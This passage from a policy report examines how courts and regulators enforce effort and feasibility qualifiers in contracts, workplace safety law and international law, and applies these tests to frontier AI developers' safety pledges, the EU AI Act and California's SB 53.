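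Bloor lost his claim under the other clause because Falstaff was still selling more than 500,000 barrels a year and so hadn't substantially discontinued distribution. Had he won, the clause would have produced about $2.8 million, counting from September 1975. Although that clause set a fixed price, the vaguer promise of best efforts covered what Falstaff had done.

### Williams v. Energy Transfer: a duty to help

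Falstaff controlled its own marketing, but many promised results depend on someone else. Energy Transfer Equity agreed to merge with another energy company, Williams, on condition that Energy Transfer's tax lawyers issued a formal opinion about the deal. It promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain the opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the merger. The lawyers declined to issue the opinion, and Energy Transfer terminated the agreement.

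The trial court ruled for Energy Transfer, emphasising that nothing showed it had caused the lawyers to refuse. In March 2017 the Delaware Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. According to McCarter & English's *Williams Companies, Inc. v. Energy Transfer Equity, L.P*, the promises required Energy Transfer to help bring about the result as well as not obstruct it, so it had to take all reasonable steps to get the opinion.

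Williams still lost. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, Energy Transfer had to prove that any breach hadn't materially contributed to the missing opinion. It met that burden because the trial court had found that Energy Transfer's inaction didn't affect the lawyers' decision.

Suppose an AI company signed a contract promising reasonable efforts to have an outside laboratory test its model. Under the approach in Williams, the company would probably be in breach if it waited for a laboratory to volunteer and never contacted one. But it could avoid liability by proving that every suitable laboratory would have refused.

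### Do "best" and "reasonable" differ?

Thau (2021) points out in *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* that most US jurisdictions have rejected the idea that "best efforts" is more demanding than "reasonable efforts". These include New York and Delaware, whose courts matter most for corporate contracts. Many lawyers nonetheless think of effort standards as a scale. According to *Commercially Reasonable Efforts*, a note on the Energy Transfer case, the court found that even "commercially reasonable efforts" required all reasonable steps, although the agreement used two different phrases, which might suggest that the parties intended two different duties. The note therefore suggests defining the phrase, so that a client doesn't take on a much stronger duty than it intended.

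Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many merger disputes, followed Williams in Akorn v. Fresenius in 2018. It held that a party that promises "commercially reasonable efforts" must take all reasonable steps if the contract doesn't define the term. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision the same year.

Courts elsewhere have been less willing to enforce these promises. In Kraftco v. Kolbus (1971), for example, an Illinois appeals court held that a promise of best efforts hadn't created a contract because the obligations weren't mutual. Where courts do enforce effort clauses, whether the contract defines the effort may matter more than whether it says "best" or "reasonable". A company that changed "reasonable efforts" to "best efforts" in a safety pledge might therefore sound more committed without taking on a heavier duty.

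### Whose efforts are the benchmark?

Delaware judges have examined detailed definitions of effort in several disputes over earnouts. An earnout is part of a company's purchase price that the buyer pays only if the business later reaches agreed milestones, such as approval of a drug. After the sale, the buyer runs the business and can save money by letting it miss a milestone. Sellers therefore often ask for an effort standard, which may be outward-facing, inward-facing or a mix of both.

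#### Himawan v. Cephalon: a company in the buyer's position

The drug company Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics, which was developing a drug for two conditions. According to the Delaware courts, Cephalon had discretion over development but owed commercially reasonable efforts to reach milestones that triggered payments to Ception's former stockholders. The stockholders received $200 million for the first condition. They sued after Cephalon and its later acquirer, Teva, never reached the milestones for the second, which were worth another $200 million.

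The contract measured the buyer against a company with similar resources and expertise, and allowed for the work and money the project needed. The judge considered comparing the buyer with real competitors or with a hypothetical similar company in the buyer's circumstances. After the trial, he chose the hypothetical company because no real one had faced the same conditions.

The imaginary company could consider its own costs, including the milestone payments. Suppose that finishing a drug would cost $350 million and bring in $500 million, for a gain of $150 million. A $200 million milestone payment would turn that gain into a $50 million loss, and a reasonable company might then abandon the project. The stockholders lost, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in an order, *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025).

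#### The Alexion case: a typical company in the industry

Alexion bought another drug developer, Syntimmune, in 2018 for $400 million upfront and up to $800 million in milestone payments. It promised seven years of commercially reasonable efforts, defined as those typically used by similar companies developing similar products. Judge Zurn's opinion in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2024) found that this definition depended more on other companies' practices than the definition in Cephalon's contract did. Alexion could take expected profits into account only as a typical company would. Its own interests mainly limited how much it had to do, since it didn't have to act against prudent business judgment.

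Zurn also had to imagine a typical company, because none of Alexion's competitors had worked under the same conditions. Their conduct still helped her decide what such a company would do. Both sides presented evidence about four competitors, called expert witnesses and examined how Alexion had treated the drug earlier.

The stockholders alleged three breaches and proved one. Zurn found no breach in Alexion's decisions to move much of the drug's funding to other projects in 2020 and to concentrate on an injection under the skin instead of an intravenous version. She found that Alexion breached the contract by ending the programme in December 2021. AstraZeneca had acquired Alexion that July after promising investors $500 million in recurring savings, and Alexion had put every programme under review. Alexion mainly attributed the decision to new trial data, but two experts, including one from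 AstraZeneca, had seen no safety concern in the data.

In June 2025 the court awarded more than $180 million for breach of the effort clause, according to Goodwin's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* (2025). Zurn also found that the drug had already reached another milestone, for which Alexion owed $130 million. The court was still settling the final judgment on August 3, 2026, when Zurn issued a letter decision, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2026), on how to offset about $12 million that Alexion had won over defective drug supplies.

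#### Fortis v. Johnson & Johnson: the buyer's own priority products

Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5.75 billion for Auris Health, which made surgical robots. Up to $2.35 billion of that was in earnouts tied to regulatory milestones, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026). The robots reached none of the milestones, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former stockholders.

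This contract set an inward-facing standard, which required Johnson & Johnson to follow its usual practice for its own "priority medical device products" with similar commercial potential and at a similar stage. In September 2024 the trial court awarded more than $1 billion after finding that the company had broken that promise and committed fraud.

The appeal reduced the award but left most of the ruling in place. Justice LeGrow's opinion in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) held that the word "priority" limited the company's freedom to put other business concerns first, so it couldn't demote the milestones whenever profits or competition favored doing so. On January 26, 2026, the trial court entered a final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis. That sum reflects more than the breach of the effort clause, because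 the Supreme Court also upheld a finding of fraud based on a false statement by Johnson & Johnson's chief executive.

These cases suggest that an outward-facing standard is not always stricter than an inward-facing one. Cephalon's standard was partly outward-facing, yet it allowed the buyer to consider its own costs, and the buyer won. Johnson & Johnson's standard was inward-facing, but it referred to products that the company already treated as priorities. The 2023 White House commitments similarly required a company's protection against insider threats to match the protection it gave its most valuable trade secrets. That standard could be demanding if a court could examine how the company protected those secrets, but the voluntary commitments give outsiders no right to find out.

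### Can a court limit a party's discretion?

A contract may also leave a decision to one party, much as "as appropriate" does in a safety framework. In Delaware, the implied duty of good faith can limit that discretion, so the party is not necessarily the sole judge of whether it has complied. According to LeGrow's opinion, a court may require a party to act reasonably and in good faith if it uses its discretion over a central part of the deal to defeat the deal's purpose.

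However, courts use this power sparingly, as the Fortis appeal shows. The contract tied the milestones to a regulatory route for devices similar to ones already on the market. The US Food and Drug Administration closed that route for one robot's first planned use, leaving a more demanding review. The trial court held that good faith required Johnson & Johnson to pursue the affected milestone through the new route. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and had assigned regulatory risk to the sellers. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026), the ruling removed $300 million from the award.

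The express effort clause protected the sellers more. It still required Johnson & Johnson to pursue other regulatory milestones through the new review, because the change did not materially affect time or cost. Implied good faith may stop a party from abusing its discretion, but a court won't use it to add a protection that the parties could have negotiated.

### What makes an effort clause enforceable?

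Courts have enforced wording as vague as "a high volume of sales", so vagueness alone doesn't make a promise unenforceable. Four other conditions made enforcement possible in these cases. Anthropic's promise of "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard is a useful comparison because it is closer to a contractual effort clause than most AI pledges. Suppose a competitor introduced a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost, and Anthropic did nothing.

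1. **A counterparty with a loss.** Falstaff owed the seller 50 cents a barrel, and Alexion owed Syntimmune's stockholders a stated sum for each milestone. Anthropic made its promise in a public policy, not in return for payment from a particular party. The public would bear most of the harm from a missing safeguard, and there might be no measurable loss until an accident happened. Whether the public could sue over such a promise without a contract is a separate question.

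2. **Compelled disclosure.** The Alexion trial produced more than 3,400 exhibits. They included a 2022 study report that found "no impact" on key measurements, which matched the contract's test for a milestone. Less than two months before the trial was due to begin, Alexion issued a version that replaced "impact" with "reduction". Zurn compared the two and gave the new version no weight. Outsiders have no right to see how Anthropic compares the costs of safeguards.

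3. **A benchmark.** Anthropic's promise does have one, namely the competitor's safeguard. "Significantly better" is vague, but expert witnesses could help a court apply it, just as they helped Brieant decide which beers were comparable with Ballantine.

4. **A remedy.** Courts usually award money, but they can also order a party to make the promised effort. In a dispute called Hexion, Delaware's Court of Chancery did this for a buyer that had promised efforts to finance a merger, according to *Delaware Court Refuses to Enjoin Buyer From Terminating Merger Agreement* (2018). Anthropic's policy gives outsiders no comparable remedy.

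Even if all four conditions were met, contract law could be too slow to prevent harm. Brieant ruled in July 1978, more than three months after Falstaff's royalty period had ended. Alexion dropped its drug in 2021, and the parties were still arguing about interest in 2026. Money paid years later can make up for lost royalties, but it is a poor substitute for a safeguard that a company should have installed before releasing a dangerous model.

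The companies in these cases also couldn't change their promises on their own. Falstaff would have needed the seller's agreement to replace "best efforts" with something weaker, whereas Anthropic can amend its policy through its own procedures. If Anthropic changed "a significant effort" to "best efforts", its benchmark would stay the same and nobody outside the company would gain a right to enforce the promise.

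## How do regulators and international courts give force to "practicable", "feasible" and "highest possible"?

Contract law mostly helps the people to whom a company made its promise, but statutes and treaties can also protect others. Many of these statutes and treaties contain feasibility qualifiers. British employers must protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". US regulators must protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, each country's plan is supposed to reflect its "highest possible ambition". Judges and regulators have built demanding duties on all three phrases, largely by deciding what counts as an excuse and who has to prove it.

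### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain

The British test comes from Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), a claim over a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

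Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains the test for reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) in *ALARP "at a glance"*. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits, so it may have to spend £3 to prevent £1 of harm. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it would adopt the measure only if the benefits exceeded the costs.

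UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the files of a pipeline operators' association, includes a worked example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years. An explosion there would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200, and the chance of one is about 1 in 100,000 a year.

| Harm prevented | People × value of each case × yearly chance × years | Benefit |
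|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,250,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £6,250 |
| Serious injuries | 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 | £550 |
| Total | | £8,200 |

The benefit of removing this risk is about £8,200. Because the consequences are severe, the checklist multiplies that benefit by a gross disproportion factor of 10, so it might be reasonably practicable to spend up to about £8,200 × 10 = £82,000. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it. If the company could refuse any measure that cost more than its benefit, the limit would be £8,200.

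Those values date from 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. With that figure, the first line becomes 20 × £2,264,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £11,320, which would justify spending ten times that, £113,200, to prevent the deaths alone. The other two lines can't be updated directly because HSE now groups injuries by days off work.

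No court has fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. Its specialists have used rule-of-thumb factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 for pipeline operators that haven't set their own.

The probability usually matters more than the factor. HSE calls it "obviously proportionate" to spend £1 million on preventing an explosion that could kill 150 people. If that explosion were as unlikely as the one in the checklist and caused injuries in the same ratio to deaths, the limit would be £82,000 × 150 ÷ 20 = £615,000, and the company could refuse to spend £1 million. HSE's conclusion is therefore obvious only if the explosion is more likely than the one in the checklist.

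Companies therefore have to test their assumptions. Based on the estimated chance of an explosion, the plant's owner would seem to be well within its rights to refuse a £200,000 safeguard. If the true chance was three times the estimate, the limit would rise to £246,000 and the owner would have to install it. Estimates for rare accidents can easily be wrong by a factor of three, so a refusal by so narrow a margin is not convincing under UKOPA's checklist.

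The checklist also limits what a company may count as a cost. The company may include installation, training and business lost during a shutdown, but not the price of a deluxe version of the safeguard. If a shutdown only postpones production, as when oil stays in the ground for another month, the company can count only the interest on the postponed income and some operating costs, not the income itself.

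#### When the calculation doesn't apply

Most British cases don't involve this calculation. Inspectors usually compare a company's controls with "good practice", meaning standards that HSE, after discussions with employers, unions and others, has recognised as satisfying the law. A company can't use a cost calculation to avoid good practice, although it may choose another method that is at least as effective.

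The best company's practice doesn't automatically become the minimum for others. If a few employers adopt stricter controls, HSE tells its inspectors not to require them of other employers until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. An employer may also relax its own stricter standard, as long as it still meets the accepted one.

A company also cannot use cost to justify an intolerable risk. HSE's upper limit on the yearly chance of death is 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public and 1 in 1,000 for a worker. Companies must reduce risks above these limits almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for major-hazard sites that HSE has since withdrawn.

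#### The defendant has to prove it

Breaking the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is a crime. Prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime, but *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974) requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did.

In 1975, an MP asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the law required them to (Hansard, 1975). The appeal court in the Falstaff case later put a similar burden on the brewer. The reversed burden gives companies a reason to keep records, since a company that never considered a safeguard will struggle to prove that the safeguard was impracticable.

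The penalties can be substantial. A court fined Wedge Group Galvanizing £566,666 on October 14, 2026, after a young man was severely injured (HSE, 2026). Inspectors can also act when nobody has been hurt. HSE's *Esso fined £1 million after major gas leak at Fawley refinery* describes how a corroded steel tower collapsed and released flammable gas near workers, injuring no one. Esso had known about the corrosion since at least 2010 but had failed to control it.

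Some people question how firmly the law supports HSE's approach. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* notes that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and came 25 years before the 1974 act. HSE acknowledges that the courts have not given authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate.

#### The European challenge

The European Commission thought the British qualifier was too weak. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and didn't mention practicability. Its preamble said that safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". The Commission argued that employers should be responsible for any harm at work except in exceptional circumstances, whereas British employers could avoid liability by proving that a precaution would have cost too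 much.

The UK replied that the defence was narrow and that its courts applied the test objectively, without considering whether the particular employer could afford the precaution. If that is right, the British test is stricter than a promise of best efforts, because Falstaff's finances limited what it had to do.

The Commission lost *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) in the European Court of Justice. The judges held that the directive didn't require employers to be liable for accidents that weren't their fault. The Commission had also conceded that employers needn't eliminate every risk, which made it hard to explain what duty the British clause had removed. The Commission had to prove a breach and hadn't done so, which is a weaker finding than a ruling that the British clause was adequate. McDonald (2007) warned in *Being reasonable* that the matter might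 not be settled.

### "Feasible" in the United States

Under US law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must set limits on toxic materials that ensure, "to the extent feasible", that no employee suffers serious harm. Congress added that phrase because a senator feared the original text could let the government close every business in the country, according to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*.

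In 1978 OSHA limited cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, or "brown lung". At least 35,000 current and retired cotton mill workers, about 1 in 12, had the most disabling form of the disease. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. Cotton companies sued, arguing that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between the limit's costs and benefits.

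The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). The majority held that "feasible" means "capable of being done", and that Congress had already decided how to balance costs against benefits by putting workers' health above everything except what would make protecting it unachievable. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears disputes between OSHA and employers, had been weighing costs against benefits under its own precedent, but recognised in *Sun Ship Inc* (1982) that the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible" ruled this out.

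Lower courts divide feasibility into two parts, technological and economic. A limit is technologically feasible if companies already have the technology to meet it, or could refine and distribute an already conceived technology by the deadline. OSHA can therefore demand a level of protection that no company has yet achieved. A limit is economically feasible if it doesn't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, even if some weak companies would fail. As a first check, OSHA presumes a limit is economically feasible if it costs an industry less than 1% of revenues and less than 10% of profits.

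The US test can demand more than the British one. Suppose an industry has revenues of $2 billion and profits of $100 million, and better ventilation would cost it $8 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenues and 8% of profits, so OSHA would presume the industry could afford it. Suppose also that the ventilation prevents harm worth only $500,000 a year. A British company could probably refuse to install it, because the cost is 16 times the benefit and so grossly disproportionate. US companies couldn't refuse if OSHA had shown a significant risk to health.

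In practice, OSHA often achieves less than this reading allows, because it has to prove feasibility with substantial evidence. Its information comes mainly from workplace visits and industry surveys, which are slow and mostly show what companies already do. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* argues that this makes it difficult for the agency to require much more than common practice.

OSHA's limit for hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen used in pigments and metal plating, shows how much risk can remain. OSHA proposed 1 microgram per cubic metre of air but settled on 5, because many workplaces couldn't reach 1 through ventilation and changes in working methods. At 5 micrograms, it expected between 10 and 45 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers exposed for 45 years. Averaged over that period, the higher figure is 1 death per 1,000 workers a year, which is HSE's upper limit for any worker. OSHA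 could have required more workers to wear respirators, but it excluded respirators when deciding what was technologically feasible. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* questions whether the law permits that. The agency that applies "feasible" therefore retains a good deal of discretion, even when a court has defined the word strictly.

### Due diligence between states

International law has no inspectorate like HSE or OSHA. When a treaty requires states to try to prevent something, courts ask whether a state showed due diligence, meaning the effort a responsible state with the same knowledge and abilities would have made.

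The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, explained this standard in Bosnia v. Serbia (2007). In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces had murdered more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent this genocide, though not that Serbia had committed it. The Genocide Convention states that duty without a qualifier, but the court treated it as an obligation of conduct, under which states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide as far as possible.

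The court then made the duty demanding in three ways. The duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should have learned of it, so a government can't avoid the duty by not asking. A state with more influence over the people likely to do the killing has to do more, and Serbia had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb forces. A state also can't excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded where one would not.

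In the Delaware case, Energy Transfer avoided liability because its inaction had made no difference. At the ICJ, whether Serbia's efforts would have made a difference affected only the remedy. The court declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no compensation, because nobody could show with enough certainty that those efforts would have prevented the genocide.

In its advisory opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025, the ICJ applied due diligence to a much softer text, the Paris Agreement. Under the agreement, each country prepares its own plan for cutting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution. Each new plan is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. This wording seems to give countries discretion, since a country that chooses its own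 target could presumably also decide what its highest ambition is.

The court held unanimously that this discretion has limits. A country must prepare its plan with due diligence, and the standard is stringent because climate change is a serious threat. Together, the plans must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Preparing and submitting a plan is an obligation of result, so a country that submits nothing is in breach whatever its reasons. Carrying out measures to achieve the plan's aims is an obligation of conduct. What a country owes depends partly on its past emissions and its level of development, so a rich country can't defend a weak plan by comparing it with a poor country's.

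The opinion is not binding in the way a judgment between two states is, and the court didn't assess any particular country's plan. Nobody yet knows how far a target could fall short before a court found that it wasn't the highest possible. The opinion still rules out the argument that a target is adequate merely because the country chose it.

### The five questions applied to the three systems

| Question | British workplaces | US workplaces | International law |
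|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether someone kept the duty? | HSE's inspectors, then a criminal court. | OSHA sets a limit, and courts review whether it was feasible. | An international court, if it has jurisdiction. |
| Against what benchmark? | Recognised good practice, then gross disproportion. | What the industry can do and survive. | What a state with that knowledge and capacity could have done. |
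| On what record? | The company's risk assessments and HSE's investigation. | OSHA's visits and surveys, and evidence from interested groups. | Evidence from states, and their published plans. |
| Who can challenge the decision? | A company can contest a prosecution. | Industry and trade unions can both challenge a limit. | Another state, and UN bodies can request an opinion. |
| What follows from a breach? | A criminal conviction and a fine. | Penalties for employers that exceed the limit. | A declaration, and compensation if the breach caused the loss. |

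Unions challenged the cotton dust limit as not strict enough. In all three systems, someone other than the party with the duty can decide whether that party did enough. Most AI pledges don't provide for this.

### Could these tests work for frontier AI?

A court could apply the British test to an AI developer if a statute told it to, but the calculation would often be useless. Suppose a filter would cost £1 million a year and eliminate the risk that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people. At HSE's current figure, preventing those deaths is worth £2.264 billion. If the chance is 1 in a million a year, the yearly benefit is £2,264, and a developer required to spend up to 10 times the benefit would have to spend at most £22,640. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, that limit rises to £22.64 million. The developer could refuse the filter on the first estimate but would have to install it on the second,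 and there are no accident records from which to judge which is closer.

Uncertainty on that scale makes the burden of proof more important than the wording of the standard. Under a rule like section 40, the developer would have to prove that the filter wasn't reasonably practicable. It would struggle to do so with estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, so the rule would tend to produce strict safeguards. Under the US approach, the regulator would have to produce substantial evidence that developers could adopt the filter, and the same uncertainty would tend to produce weak safeguards.

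The British approach could go too far, though. UKOPA's pipeline guide, which draws on Irish guidance, tells companies to take precautions when they can't assess a benefit well enough. Nearly every proposed AI safeguard has uncertain benefits, so a regulator that applied this advice literally could demand all of them. HSE partly avoids this by relying on good practice and reminding its inspectors that they can't insist on every conceivable control.

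Good practice is scarce in AI, but HSE has a procedure for new technologies. A company follows whatever good practice exists, then considers what else it could do, with a presumption in favour of doing it. HSE's withdrawn guide for major-hazard sites put this as two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" A developer could answer both without knowing any probabilities. A developer that released a model without outside testing would have to list that testing as something more it could have done and give a reason for skipping it. An inspector could check a reason such as "No qualified laboratory was free until March", but not "We did not consider it appropriate", which only restates the decision.

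Recognised good practice would also help with the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards when competitors do. If a regulator had recognised a minimum standard for misuse filters, a competitor with worse filters would be in breach, and other companies couldn't cite it as a reason to relax their own. But the regulator would first have to choose the minimum, and under HSE's approach it couldn't just combine the best provision from each company's framework, as SaferAI did, and require everyone to meet the result.

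The US definition of "feasible" could cover safeguards that nobody has built yet. RAND considers it currently impossible to secure a model against the most capable state attackers. A regulator with OSHA's powers could still require that level of security by a future date if it showed that the necessary technology was likely to be ready by then.

The economic half of the US test would be harder to apply. A developer that spends everything it earns on computing power has no profits, so the cost of any safeguard would exceed 10% of its profits. OSHA may let marginal companies fail, but frontier AI has so few developers that losing one could change the industry's competitive structure.

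When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it argued that one careful developer achieves little by stopping if the others carry on. The ICJ rejected a similar argument about futility in its Srebrenica ruling, because efforts that fail separately may succeed together. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic also feared that pausing alone would make the world less safe. A court applying due diligence could accept that as a reason not to pause. It would then probably ask whether the developer had used its influence in other ways, such as by pressing for regulation or proposing a joint pause.

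The ICJ's climate opinion is harder to apply to AI because it depends on a shared goal. The court could limit each country's discretion over its own emissions target because the targets together have to keep warming to 1.5°C. AI companies set their own risk thresholds under the Seoul commitments, but they have not agreed on a maximum for the combined risk.

HSE's upper limit for members of the public could be a starting point. Suppose there was a 1% chance that one developer's models would kill everyone within ten years. Each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times what HSE considers tolerable, and the developer couldn't defend it by citing the cost of safeguards. The developer would no doubt dispute the 1%, which would be somebody's judgement rather than an accident rate. A regulator would have to decide in advance whose estimate counts, and what happens if the developer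 can't show that its own is better.

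## How do AI laws use these phrases, and who enforces them?

A statute lets Britain's safety regulator reject a company's view of what is practicable. Some AI laws now give authorities a similar power, but they differ in who writes the words the authorities enforce. Lawmakers wrote the qualifiers in the European Union, while in California each company writes most of its own.

### The qualifiers in the EU's AI Act

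The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. The act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Several duties gained or changed a qualifier during the negotiations.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks by design (Article 9) | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" |
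| Errors in data (Article 10) | "free of errors" | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |
| Coping with faults (Article 15) | "resilient" | "as resilient as possible" |
| Staff's knowledge of AI (Article 4) | No such duty | "to their best extent" |

The word "technically" in Article 9 could make the duty stricter than Britain's "reasonably practicable". US courts separate technological from economic feasibility, and Article 9 mentions only the first, so a company might not be allowed to reject a safer design just because it is expensive. But Article 9 covers only risks that a company can "reasonably" reduce or eliminate through design or by informing users, and a company could argue that an expensive fix isn't reasonable.

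Article 15's requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" may be stricter than a requirement that they simply be resilient. Taken literally, it has no upper limit, because engineers can nearly always add another backup.

Article 4 is the weakest of the four. Companies must take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who use AI know enough about it. The standard depends partly on the company, because a bank can do more than a corner shop, and the act sets no specific fine for breaching the duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments and the Commission itself to encourage AI literacy, which would leave companies with no literacy duty of their own.

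### Why lawmakers hedged the duty on data

The original Article 10 shows why an unqualified duty can be bad. Suppose a company trains a recruitment system on 1 million past applications, 2% of which contain an error. Each round of checking costs €200,000 and catches 90% of the remaining errors.

| Round of checking | Errors left | Cost of each error removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | – |
| First | 2,000 | €11 |
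| Second | 200 | €111 |
| Third | 20 | €1,111 |

Under the 2021 wording, the company would still be in breach after the third round, and so would practically every other developer. An authority can enforce a rule that everyone breaks only by choosing whom to punish, so enforcing the proposal would have required a great deal of discretion, though its wording allowed none.

The final wording lets an authority distinguish a company that checked its data from one that didn't. It doesn't settle when the company may stop checking, since another round is always possible. But Article 10 also ties data quality to the system's intended purpose. Two hundred errors randomly scattered among a million applications would probably make little difference to a recruitment system. If all 200 wrongly marked disabled applicants as unsuitable, the company would have a much weaker case for stopping.

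### Who decides what is possible?

For most high-risk uses, the company first assesses whether its own system complies, and keeps technical documentation that national authorities can demand. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make the qualifiers more specific, and a company that follows the officially recognised ones is presumed to comply with the law. A standard could, for example, specify how to measure errors in data and when to stop checking. The British regulator uses good practice in a similar way. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the act means.

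The standards were late, which was one of the main reasons for delaying the duties. Companies were due to start complying in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, no authority can fine a company for failing to make its data as free of errors as possible. After that, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

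Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, which already apply. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that the duties cover models trained with at least 10^25 calculations and deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, the Commission's specialist regulator, grants a waiver. The Commission could enforce the duties from August 2026, with fines up to the same maximum.

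A Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the act, and it replaces some of the act's hedges with numbers. For instance, the act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the code, they have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, so an authority can tell from the dates whether a report was late.

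Other parts of the code keep their qualifiers but set minimum requirements. Developers choose which attackers their security must stop, but must include insiders and outsiders who aren't working for a state. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, by comparison, exempted sophisticated insiders. Developers must also have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test new models, with "adequate" time and access. The code recommends giving them at least 20 working days. A developer can skip the independent evaluation if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, so disputes are likely to centre on that comparison.

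Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed its safety chapter, but Meta declined. As Kodama and Chen note, a company that doesn't sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance and may get more requests for information.

### California enforces the company's own words

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework.

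The duty to "comply with" the framework is unqualified, but the company decides most of what the framework says. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. A company that writes that it may consult outside experts when it considers this useful has arguably described its approach.

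The law itself sets some firm requirements. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Other requirements contain familiar hedges. Companies must review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate". Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

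Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. *California § 22757.15* (2026), Counsel Stack's copy of the penalty section, shows that the amount depends on severity. The legislature had considered a maximum of $10 million, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

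For the largest developers, $1 million is very little. Gallagher reported in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million.

### The incentive to hedge

Suppose two developers each release ten models. One promised outside tests of every model but had only nine tested, while the other said it "may" commission outside tests and commissioned none. Under SB 53, the first developer could owe up to $1 million, but the second has complied with its framework. Legal advisers at both companies would therefore favor hedged wording.

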